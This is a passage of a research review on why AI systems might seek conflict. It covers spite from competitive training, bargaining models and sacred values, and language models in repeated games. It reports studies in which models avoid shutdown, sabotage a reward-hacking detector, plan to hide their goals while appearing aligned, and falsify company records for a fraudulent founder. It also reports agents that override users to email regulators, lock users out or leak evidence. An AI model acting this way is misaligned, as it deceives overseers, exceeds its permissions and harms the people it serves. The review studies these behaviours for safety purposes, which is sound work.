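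Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply Schaffer's idea to the choice between settling and fighting. They pair players at random and offer each pair a fixed division of a prize. A player can reject the offer, which makes a fight more likely. In a fight, both players spend resources to improve their chances of winning the whole prize.

If two equally strong players care only about their own payoffs, each will accept any share of at least a quarter of the prize. Selection on relative success in a population of n players raises this minimum to (1/4) × n/(n − 1). For the month of computing time, the minimum is 7.5 days without this selection. In a population of four, selection raises it to 10 days, so the bargaining range shrinks from 15 days to 10. In a population of two, the minimum is 15 days, and an even split is the only settlement that both will accept.

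In that last case the players also spend so much on fighting that, on average, neither gains anything from it. A player offered 14 days still refuses them, because accepting would leave it 2 days behind its rival, whereas a fight is expected to leave them level. Konrad and Morath were thinking of countries whose governments copy the policies of more successful ones, but the calculation applies to any selection process that rewards relative success.

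Some AI training compares scores without creating any reason for spite. In group relative policy optimisation, a common method for language models, a model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If the model produces each answer separately, one answer can't lower another's score, so there is no incentive to do harm. That incentive appears when agents share an environment in which they can hurt each other and training ranks them against each other.

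Self-play, in which a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, can meet both conditions. The pressure is strongest when there are two players and only one can win. This is harmless in a program that only plays Go, but a general system that plays many such games might learn from them that other agents' losses are good. Clifton compares selecting the agents that do best against their opponents to the evolutionary pressures thought to produce spite. Macé and colleagues add that competition between teams could select for hostility to outsiders.

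Developers can remove much of this incentive by changing how they score agents. Macé and colleagues suggest using absolute scores, rewarding agents for benefiting others, and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They make an exception for safety methods that need AI systems to compete, such as Debate, in which two systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Developers won't easily give up useful training, so these changes must not make their systems much less capable.

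Tournaments are another source of this pressure. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld considers contests in which people submit programs to play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The organisers usually reward the highest-ranked programs. Suppose a program can secretly reduce its opponent's score by 100 points without affecting its own. This wouldn't earn it any points but could improve its rank, so a program designed to rank highly would do it, even if it lost a few points of its own.

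His solution is to split the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against programs in the other group, and the organisers rank each group separately, so no program competes for rank with anyone it plays. In the worked example, the rival's loss of 3 points no longer affects the comparison, but the agent still loses 1 point, so selection works against the act even if each group is very small.

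The split means that each program meets only about half as many opponents, so its score is a less reliable measure of its quality. It also fails if outsiders combine the two rankings and treat the overall winner as the real one. Oesterheld guesses that the incentive for spite was fairly weak in most past tournaments, because their simple games offered few ways to hurt others at little loss to oneself. Richer environments would probably offer more. A large field doesn't always help, because two leading programs that recognise each other may have strong reasons to fight even among a hundred others.

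In the closest experiment with language models, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences by writing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. They report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These behaviors persisted even when the models had instructions to stay truthful.

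Nobody had asked these models to deceive anyone, so the study shows that training to win can produce harmful behaviour as a by-product. But the models misled their audiences because it helped them win. They had no opportunity to accept a loss purely to make a competitor worse off, so the study did not test for spite. Simulated audiences may also be easier to fool than real ones.

### What models could learn from people

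There are plenty of examples of people acting out of spite. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) describes a well-known experiment in which participants could pay to destroy each other's money, and a majority did.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, studied groups of four people who could contribute to a shared fund and then punish one another. Each point of punishment cost the punisher 1 unit and the victim 3, the same figures as in the worked example. They tested 16 participant pools from around the world. In some places people punished only those who gave little, but in others they punished generous contributors just as much, sometimes enough to cancel the benefit punishment usually has for cooperation.

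In a group of four, punishing someone doesn't change the punisher's position relative to the average of the others, but the punisher gains 2 units relative to the victim. Some of this punishment could therefore come from a wish to get ahead of a particular person. It could also be revenge by people who had been punished for giving little and guessed who had punished them. The payments alone don't distinguish these motives.

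The 2019 review of revenge that Macé and colleagues cite also reports that people choose a punishment to fit the offence more than to prevent future harm. In economic games they take revenge on partners they know they'll never meet again. They often say they wanted to deter the other person, but they may have come up with this justification afterwards. Researchers also disagree about whether people punish wrongs done to strangers as readily in ordinary life as in the laboratory.

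A system could learn hostile habits by copying people. If a company trains its negotiating system on the records of human negotiators, and some of them retaliate when it gains them nothing, a system that also retaliates will match the records better. Ratings could have the same effect. Suppose a rater compares two replies to a supplier who has missed a deadline, and prefers the one that punishes the supplier. Training on that preference will make punitive replies more likely, whether the rater wanted to deter future delays or was just annoyed.

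A subtler problem is that a system that infers what people want from what they do may mistake an error for ill will. Negotiators often make what researchers call the fixed-pie error: they overestimate how much the other side's gain must come at their expense. For example, a manager might reject a good offer because he wrongly assumes that anything the supplier likes must be bad for him. He has no wish to hurt the supplier, but a system that doesn't account for his mistake may conclude that he turned down money because he values the supplier's loss. Clifton expects such inferences to be especially difficult when several parties are involved, because the system has to work out what each person believed about the others.

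Ordinary ratings may be less likely to produce hostility, because they are much more mixed than the training sets that produced emergent misalignment. Most raters of a customer-service assistant probably prefer patience to revenge, so their ratings might well make a model less spiteful than the text it learned from in pretraining.

The risk seems greater in fields where people regard harshness as a skill, such as litigation, debt collection or military planning, because a rater might give a punishing reply a high score for looking competent. Macé and colleagues propose telling human overseers what kinds of examples to give when several parties are involved, and filtering the data before training. Filtering can remove open cruelty fairly easily, but an offer refused out of spite looks the same in the records as one refused for any other reason.

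### When a lesson spreads too far

Training tests a system only in the situations that come up during training. The system could learn a rule that works well in all of them but makes it act viciously in others.

Macé and colleagues give an example from repeated games. An agent using a strategy called grim trigger cooperates until its partner cheats once, then punishes that partner forever. If two agents learn this strategy, the threat of punishment deters both from cheating. Neither has to carry out the punishment, so the harm it would do never shows up in training, and nothing pushes the agents towards a milder version. After training, a network fault might make a late payment look like cheating. The agents would then begin an endless punishment that nobody had seen them carry out before.

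Macé and colleagues add that a simple rule may be easier to learn than a sensible one. To punish only as much as deterrence requires, a system has to estimate who is watching, whether they'll meet again and how they'll respond. A plain desire to hurt cheats requires none of these estimates and gives the same results in most training situations. As a possible human parallel, they mention religious beliefs that condemn sinners to eternal torment, which would have been hard to predict from the advantages of deterring thieves.

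The examples of grim trigger and simple rules are arguments, but experiments on reward hacking show that training a model on a narrow behaviour can lead to much worse behaviour. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the way its work is graded on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a short piece of code. They fine-tuned four models on these examples, including GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3-32B.

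After training on written examples of gaming, the models gamed new tasks and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to grading. It wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. These answers are malicious, but they are mostly statements in conversation. The results also don't show what happens when a model discovers cheating for itself, because these models were trained on examples of it.

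A study from Anthropic comes closer to that. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) first gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick was to make a program stop early with a signal that would count as success in the test. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

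When the model learned to cheat, its results worsened on all of the researchers' tests for misalignment. The training had not rewarded any of the behaviour those tests measured. When the model worked on code for a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included plans to hide those goals and appear aligned. It also cooperated with malicious people in some tests.

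This study is the strongest evidence that ordinary commercial training could make a model hostile by accident, but the researchers made cheating more likely by supplying information about it and choosing tasks on which it was possible. The study shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but it is weaker evidence of how often models learn to cheat in normal training.

The motive for the sabotage is also unclear. The model had learned to cheat, so it had a reason to weaken a tool for catching cheats, and it might have left a tool with a different purpose alone. To find evidence of spite, the researchers would have had to give the model a chance to damage work that posed no threat to it, preferably where doing so lowered its own score.

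One result suggests that what the cheating meant in context mattered more than the cheating itself. When the researchers changed a line in the instructions to say that cheating was acceptable during training, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its final misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. This is the inoculation prompting described earlier, and here it worked in reinforcement learning, a possibility Tan and colleagues had left open. It might also be useful for competitive training. A developer who needs a system to practise ruthless games could tell it that they are games, in the hope that ruthlessness won't become part of its general character.

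Standard safety training was less effective. When MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the model further on human preferences in ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in many tasks where it acted on its own. A company that checked its negotiating system only by talking to it could easily miss the problem.

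## Can benign values lead an AI into conflict?

Cruel training data and competitive scoring could each give a system a trait that most people regard as a defect. In the data-centre example, one possible motive involved no obvious defect. The first system believed that nobody should profit from fraud, whatever the consequences of stopping it. Many decent people would agree that nobody should profit from fraud but would not stop it regardless of the consequences, though some would accept even that.

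Benign values can lead to conflict in at least four ways. A system might hold a value that it refuses to compromise on. Its concern for justice might become a wish to punish. It might have to make credible threats to protect others. Or it might loyally serve a principal whose rivals have loyal AI systems of their own.

### Values that forbid a trade

Psychologists call a value sacred, or protected, when people refuse to weigh it against money or other ordinary goods. The bargaining model can include such a value. The extension below, like the earlier one for spite, is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

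A and B are again dividing a month of computing time. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each loses the equivalent of 0.1 months, or three days, by fighting. This time A believes that B's claim is fraudulent. If A voluntarily lets B have any of the time, A incurs a fixed moral penalty, m, measured in months of computing time. If A fights and loses, it incurs no such penalty, because it never consented.

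A settlement that gives A a share x is now worth x − m to it, while a fight is still worth p − cA. So A accepts any share of at least p − cA + m. B still concedes up to p + cB, which makes the width of the bargaining range:

cA + cB − m

| Moral cost m | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 days | 18 days | 6 days |
| 0.1 (3 days) | 15 days | 18 days | 3 days |
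| 0.2 (6 days) | 18 days | 18 days | 0 |
| 0.3 (9 days) | 21 days | 18 days | No deal possible |

The range disappears at m = 0.2, when A values the scruple at six days of computing time. Spite in A alone never eliminates the range, and a moderate level of it left four days.

The result depends on A treating a concession differently from a defeat. Suppose instead that A minds a fraudster getting any of the time, however that happens. The moral penalty m then applies to losing a fight as well as to conceding, so at even odds the least A accepts rises by only half of m. With m = 0.2, three days of the range remain. A's concern about its own complicity obstructs agreement more, because A can avoid complicity by fighting, even if it loses.

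People do seem to treat some concessions this way. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a large sum either on saving one child's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the child.

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to Israelis and Palestinians. Among people who regarded the disputed issue as sacred, adding a material incentive to the deal increased violent opposition to it. Opposition fell when the deal included a symbolic compromise by the other side over one of its own sacred values. In the model's terms, the material incentive raised the moral cost it was meant to offset.

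Sacred values complicate Fearon's view that parties can usually divide a stake that seems indivisible by making a payment, taking turns or drawing lots. Payments can backfire, and taking turns or drawing lots requires agreement on a procedure. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2005) found that people with strong moral convictions about an issue were less cooperative in groups that disagreed about it, and that those groups had more trouble coming up with a procedure for resolving the disagreement. The extremity and importance of people's attitudes did not fully explain the effect. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and co-authors, connects this research to war. If two sides hold incompatible sacred values about one place, as with sovereignty over Jerusalem, they may find no division acceptable to both.

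Sacred values may be less rigid than people claim, though. In a 2003 review, Tetlock reported that people often accept a forbidden trade once somebody redescribes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. A skilled negotiator can therefore lower m without making a concession in return, and a capable AI might be very good at this. But an AI might also apply its rules more consistently than people do, and some human settlements probably depend on people not closely examining what they have agreed to.

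Developers have good reason to give AI systems some rules that no incentive can override, since otherwise someone could try to offer a system enough to break them. The wording of such a rule can greatly affect whether it leads to conflict. A system can always obey a rule against committing fraud by doing nothing, but if it must never let anyone profit from fraud, it may have to fight whenever it meets a fraudster.

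### From justice to punishment

Suppose a company trains its negotiating system to recover money from suppliers who cheat. One supplier admits to overcharging and offers to repay double. A system whose goals are to compensate the company and discourage cheating should probably accept. But the system may have learned from its training that cheats ought to suffer. Double repayment might then not be enough, and the system might spend more than the supplier owes to put it out of business.

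A retributive system no longer has benign values, but it is still relevant to what causes conflict, because the company wanted something benign and nobody malevolent was involved. The previous section described how a lesson about deterrence could spread too far in this way. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the design of punishment policies among the topics it expects to work on. It wants policies that don't reinforce vengefulness or leave AI systems incapable of deterrence.

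In people, a desire for justice easily leads to a desire to punish. Althaus and his co-authors cite research showing that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive. They also mention the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who is known for a compassionate view of human nature but opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of making Hitler suffer.

In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), Alan Fiske and Tage Rai argue that most people who hurt or kill others do so from moral motives, because they feel that a relationship requires it. A father who beats a disobedient son or a gang member who avenges a friend thinks he is doing his duty. If Fiske and Rai are right, giving an AI more of our moral motives would not necessarily make it more peaceful.

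Critics think this account relies too heavily on perpetrators' own explanations and defines "moral" too broadly. Someone who attacks out of greed or anger has good reason to say afterwards that the victim deserved it. This dispute may matter less for a system that learns from human text, because the text contains the justifications whether or not they were sincere. A model could therefore learn that justice or loyalty requires hurting people.

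Althaus and his co-authors also surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how far retributive attitudes go, and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. To count as "consistent and concerning", a participant had to agree with a statement in favour of extreme punishment, choose "Forever" as its duration in a separate question, and say in another that at least 1% of people deserved it.

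Between 11% and 14% of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met this standard on the item about creating a hell, compared with between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When asked what proportion of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, more than half of the participants answered 1% or higher, and a quarter answered 7% or higher.

These numbers are alarming but not very reliable. The analysis left out about two-thirds of the people surveyed, and many of those it included gave inconsistent answers. The samples were not representative, translations may have shifted the meaning, and people who take online surveys for money often rush through them. Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge most of these problems and hope that answers to such strange hypotheticals don't reflect what anyone would really do.

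In the survey, wanting a hell had a correlation of only 0.25 with sadism and between 0.26 and 0.37 with several measures of fanaticism. Noisy answers make correlations look weaker than they are, but the survey still gives little reason to think that extreme retributivism is confined to sadists. A company that screened its staff for dark traits would probably still employ some extreme retributivists.

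### Moral conviction and fanaticism

Strong moral convictions need not be dangerous. Martin Luther King's views were radical for his time, but as Althaus and his co-authors point out, he remained open to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence. They use the term "ideological fanaticism" only for a combination of three characteristics: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. All three come in degrees, and the worst danger requires high levels of each. Someone who holds hateful beliefs but doubts them, for example, might still change his mind.

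Fanaticism also differs from malevolence. Malevolent people are mostly self-centred, whereas many fanatics are willing to die for their cause. The two often occur together in a movement, where a narcissist leads and the followers include ordinary people who want meaning and certainty.

The historical case rests on a table of the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800. The table lists fanaticism as a major driver of eight of them, including the Taiping Rebellion and the killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. The exceptions are the First World War and the Congo under Leopold II. These ten episodes account for 68% of the deaths in the 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, so their causes matter more than a sample of ten might suggest.

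Readers disputed the table in the comments. One thought that ideology is often incidental and that differences in power cause the harm, citing the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism. An author replied that costly wars are more likely between sides of similar strength, and that what a dominant power does depends on its values. Another criticism was that the table counts only intentional deaths, so attributing them to fanaticism is circular. Althaus answered that people also kill intentionally for land, money or strategic advantage, and that including famines wouldn't change the results much.

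The circularity charge seems wrong, since the table could have turned out differently. The point about power is harder to dismiss. Starting in 1800 raises fanaticism's share because it excludes the Mongol conquests and much of the slave trade. Deciding what "drove" a war also takes judgement, and the authors did this after forming their hypothesis. They acknowledge that several of their choices are debatable and that no single factor explains an atrocity.

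The most relevant comment on benign values was that great violence can coexist with liberalism, an ideology of freedom and rational order. As evidence, the commenter cited the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, with Western encouragement and intelligence support. On this view, an AI could do harm without a fanatical ideology, as long as it was confident that it was acting for everyone's benefit.

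Some fanatical values started as ordinary ones, such as fairness to the poor or devotion to God, and then lost whatever had limited them. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an essay by Althaus, explains why further thought might not restore those limits. Fanatical ideologies typically forbid doubt, so their followers would resist any process meant to improve their values. An AI trained to serve what such a person would want after reflection might conclude only that the person would become more devout.

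### Protecting others with threats

A system may have to threaten some people to protect others. Imagine an AI that manages computing for a group of hospitals. Other systems keep taking small amounts of the hospitals' reserved computing time, and each theft is too small to justify a fight. If the hospitals' system never responds, the thefts will continue until a patient is harmed. So it announces that it will disable the scheduling software for everyone after the next theft.

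Kindness makes this threat hard to believe, since a system that cares about everyone will not want to carry it out. Althaus and his co-authors say that a hateful fanatic can threaten a world war more convincingly than the friendly prime minister of a democracy can. They think this gives fanatics extra bargaining power. But a fanatic's promises are less credible than his threats, which makes it harder to reach a settlement with him.

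A benevolent system can get round this by using a program that carries out the threat automatically, as the bluffing system in the data centre did. But the program also removes the judgement that made the system safe. If a clock error makes an ordinary job look like a theft, the program will shut everybody out, including the hospitals. Two such systems can also commit themselves to incompatible ideas of fairness, as Kokotajlo's bully-punishing AGIs did.

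The hospitals' system could reduce this danger by requiring proof before it acts and by choosing a smaller penalty, such as cutting the thief's own access for a day. Deterring a small offence doesn't require threatening a catastrophe. This approach works less well when the threat to others is extreme or the protector has only one crude weapon, which was roughly the position of the nuclear powers. In those cases, good motives don't remove the risk and may increase it by making the commitment look like a duty.

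### Loyal systems on opposite sides

Two perfectly intent-aligned AI systems can still fight each other if their principals want incompatible things. Intent alignment, the property many safety researchers most want AI systems to have, determines whom a system fights for. It does not remove the ordinary obstacles to a settlement between the principals.

Loyalty can even make some of those obstacles harder to remove. Two systems might avoid a fight by showing each other the least their principals would accept. But a loyal negotiator has to keep that secret, because revealing it would weaken its principal's position.

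A loyal system also weighs the losses from a fight as its principal does. Suppose the manager of one of the data-centre companies would personally feel only a third of the company's losses. If the system serves the manager, its loss from fighting falls from three days to one, and the bargaining range shrinks from six days to four. Moderate spite on one side caused the same reduction, but here neither the manager nor the system has anything against the rival. Political scientists make a similar point about autocrats, who can start wars in which other people die.

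Loyal AI advisers might well prevent many conflicts, as long as their principals want the truth. A loyal system could tell the manager that he overrates his chances, or find a trade that neither company had thought of. Its advice would help less if the principal wants vindication, as Althaus and his co-authors say many fanatics do.

Experiments show that a model's loyalty can outweigh the interests of third parties. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put 13 models in a simulated company whose founder was closing it down. The founder had paid himself $35,000 and asked the model to help with messages and records that would hide the payment from investors. In 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records every time and GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

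The researchers looked for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour and developed this one mainly by testing it on two models, so the rates aren't a fair comparison between models. The scenario involves fraud and has no rival AI. But an assistant that will falsify accounts for its user may do little to restrain him if he wants to break a treaty.

### AI agents that act against wrongdoing

In some runs of the same scenario, the model acted against Marcus. One copy of GPT-5.5 first sent investors the misleading notice, then found stronger evidence of the fraud and told the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop taking actions. While he was away, it used his laptop to write to investors, warning them not to rely on the notice.

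Anthropic had described similar behaviour in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reported the model's safety tests. In one test, the model worked for a simulated drug company that planned to hide 55 serious adverse events and the true cause of three deaths in a clinical trial. After a user asked it a loosely related question, the model emailed American regulators and copied in a news organisation before the user could intervene.

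Anthropic found that an AI model frequently took very bold action when it had access to a command line, evidence of extreme wrongdoing, and instructions to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against normal procedure. It sometimes locked users out of systems. With subtler instructions, it acted in similar but somewhat less extreme ways.

Anthropic also searched 414 audit conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4, or 14%, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. Reporting wrongdoing was only one kind of action counted. The counts also depend on what the auditors chose to test, since a model can only report wrongdoing if the conversation includes some.

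More recent models rarely disclose secrets to outsiders on their own initiative, at least in the one scenario for which Lynch and colleagues give rates. In it, an AI company is about to publish a false claim about the safety of its new model, and its leaders tell the AI agent to drop the matter. The agent disclosed confidential information without permission in 9 of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 3 of its 20 runs, six models did so once each, and the other six never did.

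That count leaves out a less direct tactic. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 found that the company's systems had blocked its email to outside auditors. It then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee, told her which outside channels a person could use, and helped her word a post so that it wouldn't look like whistleblowing. It also told her several times that she didn't have to act. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to count such cases, but they note that Opus 4.5 disclosed information more often in an earlier version of the scenario, which had a more active human go-between.

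The same model can respond to the same facts in different ways. *why did my model do that*, an investigation into the causes of models' behaviour, describes a test in which a model is asked to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar. The model discovers that the company's main client uses its product for mass surveillance and targeting. Sometimes it adds its concerns to the email to investors, sometimes it refuses to continue, and sometimes it improves the email as asked.

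By the definition used here, whether these models are seeking conflict or enforcing reasonable rules depends partly on whether a settlement was available. Opus 4 emailed the regulators before it had asked anyone at the drug company to stop, so it couldn't have known whether the company would settle. The agent in the safety-claim scenario had tried several people inside the company first, which looks much more like enforcement as a last resort. GPT-5.5 escalated after a direct order to stop, but Marcus was away and the investors were about to act on a false figure.

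The models' messages warned possible victims or gave evidence to people who could protect them. Someone who cared about the victims would do the same, so none of this shows spite. A better test would vary whether reporting could still help. If the investors already knew about the payment and had recovered their money, a retributive model would still have a reason to write to the police about Marcus, but a protective one would not.

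Loyalty should be tested separately, and *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) has a suitable design. Each prompt describes someone who witnesses a crime, then asks a yes-or-no question about it and requests a reason for the answer. The prompts vary in how serious the crime is and how close the witness is to the culprit. If an AI negotiating for a company reported a rival for something it would overlook in its own company, it would be acting as a partisan, even if it gave justice as its reason.

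AI enforcement is risky in practice because the model may be wrong. Anthropic warned that its model could misfire when users gave it incomplete or misleading information. A rival could plant false evidence to turn an AI against its own side. Partly for such reasons, developers now tell their models to hold back. Lynch and colleagues quote OpenAI's published rules for its models, which forbid "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". In its equivalent document, Anthropic prefers that its models raise concerns or decline to continue.

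*AIs as Whistleblowers*, by contrast, argues that AI systems inside a company will have access to evidence of misconduct that few people see, and that developers could probably train them to investigate and report it in proportion to its strength. So far, nobody has tried to make models good at this, because developers treat the behaviour as unwanted. The point about ability is fair, but a policy of refusing is much easier to get right, and refusing leaves open a settlement that a public accusation may rule out. A reporting channel that the principal knows about in advance would also help to keep a settlement possible.

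### Would a benevolent system count the cost?

One might argue that truly benevolent values would not lead to conflict, because a system that cared about everyone would consider the harm that conflict would do to them. On this view, anyone who destroys a data centre over a principle cares too little about the people who needed it.

This is right in many cases. The bargaining model treats benevolence as negative spite. If A values each of B's days half as much as one of its own, s is −0.5. A will then accept as few as 6 of the 30 days, which doubles the bargaining range from 6 days to 12. Benevolence also helps when A doesn't know how much a fight would harm B. In the earlier example, the chance of a fight was 37.5% when A was indifferent to B. It falls to about 17% at s = −0.5, and to zero once A values B's days three-quarters as much as its own.

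Two benevolent systems may come into conflict if they disagree about what is good for people. Suppose A thinks B will use its computing time to do harm. A then sees any time B gets as a loss for the world, and will give up some of its own to prevent it. A bargains as a spiteful system would, but without any ill will towards B. Unlike a spiteful system, A would stop if B could show that its plans were harmless. That requires trust or inspection, however, and if the dispute is about values, inspection may not be able to settle it.

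Concern for everyone can also raise the stakes. Althaus and his co-authors observe that selfish desires are fairly easy to satisfy, and most people might be content with a galaxy or two, whereas moral goals tend to grow with the resources available because there is always more good to do. They don't think this is a fault in itself. When the same resources can serve different values, there is plenty of room for a deal. For example, someone who wants people to be happy and someone who wants them to be wise can build a society where people are both. The problem is goals that need the same resources for incompatible purposes.

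The objection also doesn't address commitment problems. Fearon's gunslingers, for example, could not trust each other's promises. Caring about each other might solve their problem, but only if each could see that the other cared. In the case of the hospitals' system, others could see that it was kind, and this encouraged theft. It considered binding itself to fight because it had correctly judged how much harm a fight would do.

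The objection has most trouble with values that forbid a trade, and the moral-cost model shows why. Give A both a moral cost of conceding and some concern for B. The width of the bargaining range becomes:

(cA + cB − m) / (1 + s)

With s = −0.5, the range is twice as wide as before for any m below 0.2. But it still disappears at m = 0.2, however much A cares about B. When B concedes as much as it is willing to, B does equally well from settling and from fighting, so A's concern for B gives A no reason to prefer the deal.

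Concern for outsiders does help. Suppose the hospitals would also lose six days of computing time in a fight, and A values their days at half of its own. A's loss from fighting then grows by three days, and with m = 0.2 the range of acceptable deals reopens to three days if A has no special concern for B. A larger moral cost would close it again, and a system that gives its principle unlimited weight will refuse every deal, however many bystanders are hurt. A developer who wants a just system to remain willing to settle must therefore decide how much harm to others should override its principles, and train the system on that limit as well as on the principles.

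## What do current models do when interests clash?

Ordinary commercial models, which nobody trained to be harmful, have played thousands of games and simulated crises against each other. Some refused to forgive, made threats or used simulated nuclear weapons. To tell whether these models prefer conflict, we would need to know what else they could have done and what they stood to gain, and few of the experiments let us determine that.

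### Forgiveness in repeated games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, but players who meet repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish defection.

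In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 two-player games of various kinds, each lasting ten rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also matched the models against simple programs. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the first round. Renaming the options, changing their order, or replacing points with dollars made no difference.

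Two further tests suggest a simpler explanation for this than unforgivingness. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the program would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. It defected even in the first round, when there was no earlier defection to retaliate against. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in round 3.

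Akata and colleagues also acknowledge that constant defection is the equilibrium when the number of rounds is known. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the tenth round, so neither can gain by building trust in the ninth, and so on back to the start. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2025, but the models in it are much older.

The game makes motives hard to infer. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points and takes 3 from the partner, so a selfish player and a spiteful one would both defect. Cooperation is more informative, because a very spiteful player would rarely choose it.

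*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) varied the model's motives by telling copies of GPT-4 to be either selfish or concerned with fairness. Two fair copies cooperated almost all the time. But a fair copy that cooperated while its partner defected cooperated again in the next round only about 2% of the time. After a partner's defection, the fair copies were slightly less likely to cooperate than the selfish ones. This is a small example of a benign value making an agent less forgiving, although an instruction to be fair may work differently from a value that comes from training.

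*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 cooperated more than people typically do in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Differences between companies' models

A harsh strategy can also be a sensible response to a short game. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested this by varying the chance that a match would end after each round. They ran seven tournaments in which small models from OpenAI, Google and, in one case, Anthropic played against each other and against standard strategies. The models were told to maximise their own total score, and made nearly 32,000 decisions.

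Theory predicts how the chance of another round should matter. Call this chance δ, and suppose that the partner plays grim trigger, so that one defection ends its cooperation for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ) points on average, while defecting at once is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays more if δ is above 0.5. The share of moves on which the newer models cooperated was:

| Chance that the match ends after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
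|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini cooperated when that was to its advantage and almost stopped when it wasn't. In the last of these tournaments, OpenAI's model kept cooperating and died out, although it averaged 2.17 points per move, close to Gemini's 2.21. Each strategy's number of copies in the next phase depended on its score relative to the average, so a small lead grew, and Gemini went from two of the 24 players to 16.

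Gemini was instructed to maximise its score, and its defections closely followed the incentive, although Payne and Alloui-Cros call it ruthless. In a tournament against the other companies' models, a learning algorithm and a random player, it cooperated on 92.5% of moves. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of the three models.

High cooperation rates are evidence against strong spite but can't rule out a milder form. As in the earlier illustration, suppose a player's utility is its own points minus s times its partner's. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, a player with s as high as 0.76 would still do better by cooperating with a partner that punishes any defection forever. A model could therefore value its partner's losses quite a lot and still cooperate throughout the tournament.

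These results come from a single run of each tournament, with inexpensive models that newer ones have replaced. More recently, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) still finds differences between companies' models, and also between model generations. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) finds that frontier models easily break public promises when it benefits them, which again suggests self-interest more than ill will.

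### Paying to punish

Spite is easier to detect when a player has to give something up to hurt someone. Researchers have therefore had language models play games like the one Herrmann and colleagues used with people, in which players contribute to a shared fund and can then pay to punish one another.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares models of several sizes in a game where players choose how much to contribute and can punish each other. The models generally punished higher contributors more, which is the opposite of what would sustain cooperation. Contributions fell slightly when punishment was allowed. A 32-billion-parameter model instead mostly punished low contributors.

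The study checks for retaliation by measuring whether models that are punished in one round punish more in the next. It also looks separately at the first round, when there is nothing yet to retaliate against. It gives the same sanction four names, including "fee" and "punishment", because a model that spends more on the sanction when its name is harsher may be responding to the word rather than to the chance to do harm.

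Small changes to an experiment can greatly change the results. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, in 9,115 runs of several games. Swapping the order of two options reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Changing what the models were told altered their behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, while only rearranging the information did so in 8 of 71.

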